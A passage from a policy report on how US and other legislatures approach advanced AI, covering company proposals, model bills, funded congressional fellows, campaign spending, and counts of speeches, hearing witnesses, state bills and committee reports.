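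OpenAI's requests have changed more. Altman called for licensing in 2023, but in March 2025 the company sought an exemption from state laws. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported that they suggested setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

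A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Measuring perplexity takes little computation, but a law based on it would have to specify the test text, since the same model would score differently on news articles and computer code. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Altman and Brockman addressed the proposal mainly to other developers. Congress would still have to decide who checks the scores and what happens to a company that ignores a limit.

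### Model bills and borrowed staff

Think tanks can also write complete bills, and they have no product to protect. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published model legislation that would have created a federal regulator for frontier AI. According to Mowshowitz, it included hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, whistleblower protection and emergency powers. It does not appear to have found a sponsor at the time, although several of its options reappeared in 2026 bills. The R Street Institute's moratorium reached a committee chairman who already wanted something like it, which seems to have helped more than having a finished text.

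Other outside groups provide staff rather than draft bills. A congressional fellow works in a member's office or for a committee, usually for about a year, while an outside organization pays the salary. Politico reported in 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy, had placed fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of research on catastrophic risks from AI, and critics worried that the fellows would turn Congress's attention toward those risks. Politico later reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies had helped pay for AI fellows placed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

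Fellows are a very direct form of the subsidy that Hall and Deardorff describe, because they add to an office's staff hours. Unlike a lobbyist, a fellow answers to the member and can work on whatever the member wants. The funder's influence comes mostly from choosing the subject and the pool of applicants. This influence is hard to measure because bills do not list the staff who drafted them. A fairly good test would be to compare offices that hosted fellows with similar offices that applied for one but did not get one.

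### Campaign money

In June, Amodei wrote that Anthropic intended to give its policy proposals "substantial financial backing". In February, the company had given $20 million to Public First Action, part of a network that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the network.

Its main opponent is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favors lighter regulation, and national rules instead of state ones. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who proposed limits on AI capabilities 15 months later. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored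 the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

The total spending by the two networks and their affiliates on the 2026 midterms is unconfirmed, as is the overall record of the candidates they backed. A high win rate alone would be weak evidence that the spending mattered. A group could back 20 candidates in safe seats and see all 20 win without its money having changed any result. The Democrats' victory in November also had many causes besides AI.

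The money could matter even if it changed no results. A legislator who saw a colleague attacked over an AI bill might decide not to sponsor one, which would be another example of Bachrach and Baratz's nondecision. Donations can also help people get meetings with legislators. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Members of Congress and senior staff were three to four times as likely to meet the attendees when the group revealed that they were donors, though the experiment did not measure any effect on votes.

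### Whether outside drafting changes votes

Text written outside a legislature often becomes law. In 2019, USA Today and its partners found that state legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills over eight years that were almost entirely copied from model legislation, and that more than 2,100 of them had passed. But these figures do not show that the text changed anyone's vote, because many of the legislators may already have wanted such a law.

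Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014) studied who uses model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a business-backed group whose members are mostly conservative state legislators. Legislators with fewer resources for developing policy relied more on ALEC's bills. This supports Hall and Deardorff's view that outside groups mainly help their allies to do more. It also suggests that such help can change which bills other members get to vote on, since an ally without staff might otherwise have introduced a milder bill or none at all.

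Anthropic's draft fits this pattern because the company says it was responding to requests from offices already working on AI. The public does not know which offices asked or whether they used any of the text. A record of who received each draft, and when, would be more useful than comparing the wording of bills afterwards.

Defenders of outside drafting usually argue that Congress lacks experts of its own. In 1995 it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical subjects. Few congressional offices could now write a workable test for when a model is too dangerous to release, and AI companies employ many of the people who could. Congress would probably write worse laws if it refused all outside help.

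This defense is stronger for advice than for finished text. A member without an expert can ask several outsiders to explain how evaluators work, and compare the answers. But few such members would notice that a 50-person limit taken from a California planning rule has a different effect in a clause on blocking models. Outside experts found the problems in Anthropic's draft within days, but only because somebody had leaked it.

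Congress has started to look for expertise in other ways. Bernie Sanders arranged a closed session for senators with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Bill Foster and Ted Lieu have also been leading House Democrats' preparations for a select committee on AI with subpoena power. Its staff could demand companies' internal test results, which they would not get from a bill drafted outside Congress.

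## What counts of speeches, witnesses and bills show

Legislatures that write bills on advanced AI attract more attention than those that don't, so a few cases can make the subject look more common than it is. Researchers have also counted speeches, hearing witnesses and bills on a much larger scale. Most of these counts cover all kinds of AI, and advanced AI is a small part of the total.

### Speeches in 33 parliaments

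Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches that members and ministers gave in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 for *Meeting the Coming Wave*, a study of how parties talk about AI's effects on work. The study shows how much of parliaments' time AI takes up, though it does not measure debate about advanced AI specifically.

The data cover only debates in the full chamber, and only the lower house where a parliament has two. They include the US House of Representatives and the British and Canadian Houses of Commons. They leave out the US Senate, the House of Lords, committee hearings, the European Parliament and South Korea, so they don't include Blumenthal's hearings or the Lords debate on a moratorium.

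The researchers first searched for words related to AI and automation in many languages, which produced 19,411 candidate speeches. They kept this search broad because they could discard irrelevant speeches later but could not recover any they had missed. They then had an AI model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each candidate in its original language, and it identified 5,317 that connected AI to work. The model also recorded whether the speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what response the speaker proposed. The researchers did not give the model the speaker's party, although the wording of a speech may sometimes reveal it.

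The model's labels for whether a speech was relevant matched the lead human coder's in 97.8 percent of 538 cases. A second coder checked 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen because they were difficult, and that coder's labels matched the model's in 85.8 percent of them.

| Response to AI at work | Examples | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Support for companies, infrastructure, a national AI strategy | 55.2% |
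| Regulation and restriction | Limits on surveillance, a say for workers, moratoria, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Reskilling, lessons in using AI | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, shorter working hours, basic income | 2.3% |

Schumer's roadmap and South Korea's Framework Act also put promoting AI ahead of restricting it, so they look fairly typical in that respect. But the figure for regulation is a poor guide to how much attention the stricter options received, because the category includes both calls for a moratorium and calls for better rules on workplace cameras. Protection for copyright, the media and creative workers was the largest topic in that category, at 36.1 percent.

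#### How small the subject is

The share of speeches about AI and work tripled from 0.19 percent in 2023 to 0.57 percent in the first four months of 2026, but that was still only about one speech in 174. Over the same period, AI candidates rose from 1.06 to 1.70 percent of all speeches, and the share of those candidates that concerned work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent.

| Out of every 10,000 speeches | 2023 | January–April 2026 |
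|---|---|---|
| AI candidates | 106 | 170 |
| Those that concerned AI and work | 19 | 57 |
| The rest | 87 | 113 |

The last row gives a rough upper limit on the number of speeches about advanced AI. The 113 would include any speech about losing control of AI that did not mention jobs, along with those on deepfakes, AI in hospitals, military drones and anything else that matched the search terms. Work accounted for 38 of the 64 additional AI speeches, so debate about everything else grew much more slowly. But the data end in April 2026, before that summer's accidents, and members may have talked about advanced AI much more since then.

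#### Party differences

Parties differed little in how often they discussed AI and work, but a lot in how they described AI's effect on workers. Among speeches that took a clear view, radical-left parties called AI a threat in about nine in ten, while conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties called it an opportunity in roughly 80 to 86 percent. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often.

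The parties' proposals largely matched those views. The radical left mostly wanted regulation, Greens were evenly split between regulation and investment, and the other parties favored investment. The radical right's position is surprising because earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for such parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that national strength and the fear of falling behind fit these parties' usual message better than workplace rules do.

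This left–right pattern probably doesn't carry over to advanced AI, because a member can welcome AI in offices and still fear a system that nobody can control. The peers who supported a moratorium came from more than one side of politics, and in Congress the Republicans Hawley and Maloy have sponsored some of the stricter bills.

The study also found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to stress opportunity and investment, even after controlling for ideology, country and year. This finding fits the cases better. British ministers did much the same when peers asked them about superintelligence.

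### Witnesses before Congress

The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual collection of AI statistics, counts 5 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Schumer's closed forums in 2023 had 174 attendances but were not hearings, so Congress may have heard more advice on AI in private than in public that year.

| Witnesses' sector | 115th Congress (2017–2018) | 119th Congress (2025 only) |
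|---|---|---|
| Industry | 13% | 37% |
| Academia | 26% | 15% |
| Government | 35% | 10% |
| Other | 26% | 38% |

Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, with 37 percent of the 102 witnesses (about 38 people), although "other" has 38 percent (about 39). The description makes sense only if "other" doesn't count as a group. That category holds everyone who fits none of the other three, including civil society and nonprofit organizations.

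The "other" category also groups together witnesses who disagree. Adam Thierer and Amba Kak, who took opposite sides on state AI laws at a House hearing in May 2025, would presumably both count as "other". A growing "other" share therefore doesn't show that legislators are hearing more from critics of the industry.

Industry's share of witnesses rose by 24 percentage points, while government's fell by 25 and academia's by 11. The number of academics testifying may still have risen, because the total number of witnesses has grown so much. The early percentages are also sensitive to small changes in the count. They are consistent with a total of 23 witnesses, three of them from industry, in which case one more executive would have raised industry's share from 13 to 17 percent.

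The sector labels also depend on judgment, as they did in Leach's study of Blumenthal's hearings. Stanford HAI's figures rose enough that the increase probably reflects a real change. But a witness's employer doesn't show what the witness asked for. Altman, for example, asked for very different things in 2023 and 2025.

Stanford HAI also sorts the witnesses into 12 subjects. General AI governance had the most, with 113 between 2017 and 2025, followed by national security and defense with 74. None of the 12 is advanced AI, so these figures don't show how many witnesses Congress has heard on it.

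### State bills and laws

State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Stanford HAI counts 150 laws for the same year. The totals are close, but the two lists of laws may differ considerably because MultiState and Stanford HAI used different criteria for what to count.

Stanford HAI includes a law only if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". This rule would exclude a deepfake law that refers only to "synthetic media", but could include a long law on another subject that uses the phrase once. According to its page *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, MultiState defines AI broadly and includes self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and study committees. This page lists 145 laws for 2025, one more than the other page.

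Others have reached quite different totals. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports 159 AI laws for 2025 and counts data center laws separately. *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* (Cato Institute, 2025) cites a National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) count of more than 1,000 bills and about 100 adopted measures. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a Future of Privacy Forum report, included only bills likely to affect companies that develop or use AI, and found 210.

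| Who counted | Bills in 2025 | Laws in 2025 | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | AI in a broad sense |
| Stanford HAI | Not counted | 150 | Laws whose text contains "artificial intelligence" |
| Babwah Brennen | Not given | 159 | AI laws, without data center laws |
| NCSL | More than 1,000 | About 100 | AI-focused measures |
| Gluck and colleagues | 210 | About 20 | Bills likely to affect companies |

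Gluck and colleagues counted a bill as enacted once both chambers had passed it, even if the governor had not signed it. Their list of about 20 enacted bills therefore includes New York's RAISE Act as it stood before Governor Hochul had it rewritten.

#### How many bills pass

By MultiState's count, 144 of the 1,208 bills from 2025 (11.9 percent) became law that year. The other counts give roughly 9 or 10 percent, so the choice of tracker affects the number of laws much more than the passage rate. The share that eventually passes will be a little higher, because many states let unfinished bills carry over into 2026.

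State legislators enacted 99 of 634 AI bills in 2024, or 15.6 percent. The next year, the number of bills nearly doubled, while the number of laws rose by less than half. On average, less than 15 percent of state bills on any subject become law, according to MultiState, so these figures don't show that legislators are especially reluctant to regulate AI.

Passage rates also differ by party and state. Democrats sponsored about 75 percent of the bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked, but Republicans sponsored about 41 percent of those that passed, so a Republican's bill was roughly twice as likely to pass. On the five most common subjects, New York considered 76 bills and passed few, while Texas considered 41 and passed more than a quarter (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa 2026, *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*). A high number of bills may mainly reflect how readily a state's legislators introduce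 them.

#### How few concern advanced AI

Only 2.9 percent of the bills in Gluck and colleagues' breakdown (six or seven bills) were about frontier or foundation models. Another 5.4 percent (11 to 13 bills) were about AI safety, a category that covers safety testing, published safety plans and whistleblower protection. Even if all of these bills dealt with advanced AI, they would make up at most 20 of MultiState's 1,208 bills, or less than 2 percent.

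The laws show the same thing. MultiState sorts the 144 as follows:

| Type of law | Number |
|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 67 |
| Places specific duties on private developers or users of AI | 28 |
| Imposes no duties, for example by setting up a study committee | 27 |
| Places duties only on public bodies | 22 |

Only two of them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set safety rules for frontier developers, so the states that have taken up advanced AI are far from typical. Two successes out of six or seven bills is a higher rate than for AI bills in general, but there are too few bills to prove anything.

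In 2026, legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). By July 1 they had enacted 109 AI laws, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Babwah Brennen found that states were most active on companion chatbots, with more than 100 bills and 14 laws, which Republican and Democratic states passed in similar numbers. A few states considered frontier safety bills, but only Illinois was then close to enacting one. Connecticut adopted only whistleblower protection.

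### Bills in Congress

Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a selection of federal AI bills up to August 3, 2026, so it can't be used to calculate a passage rate. It lists only one enacted law, the Take It Down Act. The tracker does illustrate why the number of bills is a poor guide to the number of policy options.

At least nine of the listed bills deal mainly with chatbots and children, and many of them propose similar remedies, such as checking users' ages or telling them that they are talking to a machine. A tally would show only one bill on frontier AI, FRONTIER, but its July version contains five of the options for advanced AI: safety plans, incident reports, independent audits, preemption and a power to halt a model. The last would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days on a preliminary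 finding and then for 90 days.

A bill can also contain a policy option that its title doesn't mention. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed laws meeting several conditions. One condition is that the federal government review and approve AI products before release. The bill is therefore partly a demand for licensing, but someone counting bills by subject would probably classify it under energy.

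Outside the United States, comparisons usually cover only laws that have passed. Stanford HAI counts 25 national AI laws in the US between 2016 and 2025, the most of any country in the G20, and 17 in South Korea. Yet Congress had not enacted any of the eight main options for advanced AI, while South Korea had imposed duties to address risk from the largest models. The ranking covers only countries, so it omits the European Union, whose AI Act goes further than either country's laws.

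### What members of Congress have said about AGI

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, tried to measure the views of every member of Congress. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched the web for each member's statements about AI, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored members on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much they worried about a risk to humanity, and how much they focused on China.

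The author found "roughly 20" members who took AGI seriously and named 21, about 4 percent of Congress. They were ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent. The search found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

Not all the members who took AGI seriously wanted to restrict it. The author described seven of the 21 as concerned only or mainly with beating China, and six of those seven were Republicans. One was Brett Guthrie, who had published the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The members who worried most about a risk to humanity were mostly Democrats.

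The survey has several weaknesses. The author checked many of the quotations and some of the scores, but called the scores noisy and did not say what score put a member on the list. When a search finds nothing, the member may have said nothing, or the model may have missed a local interview or a remark in committee. Jill Tokuda's rating is based on very little evidence, and her questions at a single hearing could have decided it. As one reader pointed out, politicians can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

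The survey is also old. The post has no date, but readers' comments mention AI models from late 2025, so it was probably written that winter. Five sponsors of the leading 2026 bills (Trahan, Obernolte, Jacobs, Maloy and Schiff) are not among the 21. They may have changed their minds after that year's accidents, the survey may have missed them, or they may support regulating frontier models without expecting AGI. Repeating the search would take little work and would help distinguish these explanations.

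### State committees on AI

Many states have asked a committee to study AI before passing laws on it. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found such committees in 31 states and analyzed the 18 that had published reports. Some were committees of legislators, and others answered to the governor.

The researchers scored each of 18 reports on nine areas, such as health and education. A report got 0 if it ignored AI's benefits in an area, 1 for a brief mention and 2 for a substantial discussion. They scored risks the same way, so an area could total at most 36 for benefits and 36 for risks. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, while health scored 23 for benefits and 17 for risks. No report mentioned any risk in agriculture.

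They then compared the risks in the reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalog that draws on 65 documents, mostly research.

| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

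The paper's text gives 13 percent for cyberattacks and weapons, while its table gives 16. Two of the 18 reports would be 11 percent and three would be 16.7, so the table's figure is probably correct but rounded down.

The reports also rarely discussed slowing or refusing the adoption of AI, and many treated its spread as inevitable. Company representatives were often prominent among the people the committees consulted. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and three from civic groups. But many of these committees had little reason to discuss a pause in AI development because they had a narrower job, such as advising state agencies on how to use AI. The omission may therefore not be what Bachrach and Baratz called a nondecision.

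The comparison exaggerates the gap because the repository consists of documents written to list risks, while the state reports, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge, were not. Most of the reports also date from 2023 to early 2025. The study uses California's 2023 report on generative AI and so leaves out the June 2025 expert report that shaped SB 53. Stanford HAI describes that later report as warning of biological and nuclear misuse. In its 2024 analysis of SB 1047, a California Assembly committee had also discussed AI systems escaping control, a risk that all 18 reports left out.

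### What nobody has counted

None of these datasets records which options members proposed for advanced AI, or how far each one got. The quickest way to start would be to recode the 19,411 candidate speeches that Chueri and Törnberg found, this time for licensing, a pause and the other options. They plan to publish their data. The speeches don't cover committees or upper houses, where much of the detailed discussion of advanced AI has taken place, so someone would have to add those transcripts.

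Tracing an option from a speech or hearing into a law would take more work. Researchers would need to compare each version of a bill, note which options each amendment added or removed, and match these changes to what witnesses and outside groups had asked for. Public records would be enough for a bill like SB 1047, where Anthropic's letter and the committee's amendments are both available, but not for closed forums, the EU's three-way negotiations or drafts that companies send privately to congressional offices.
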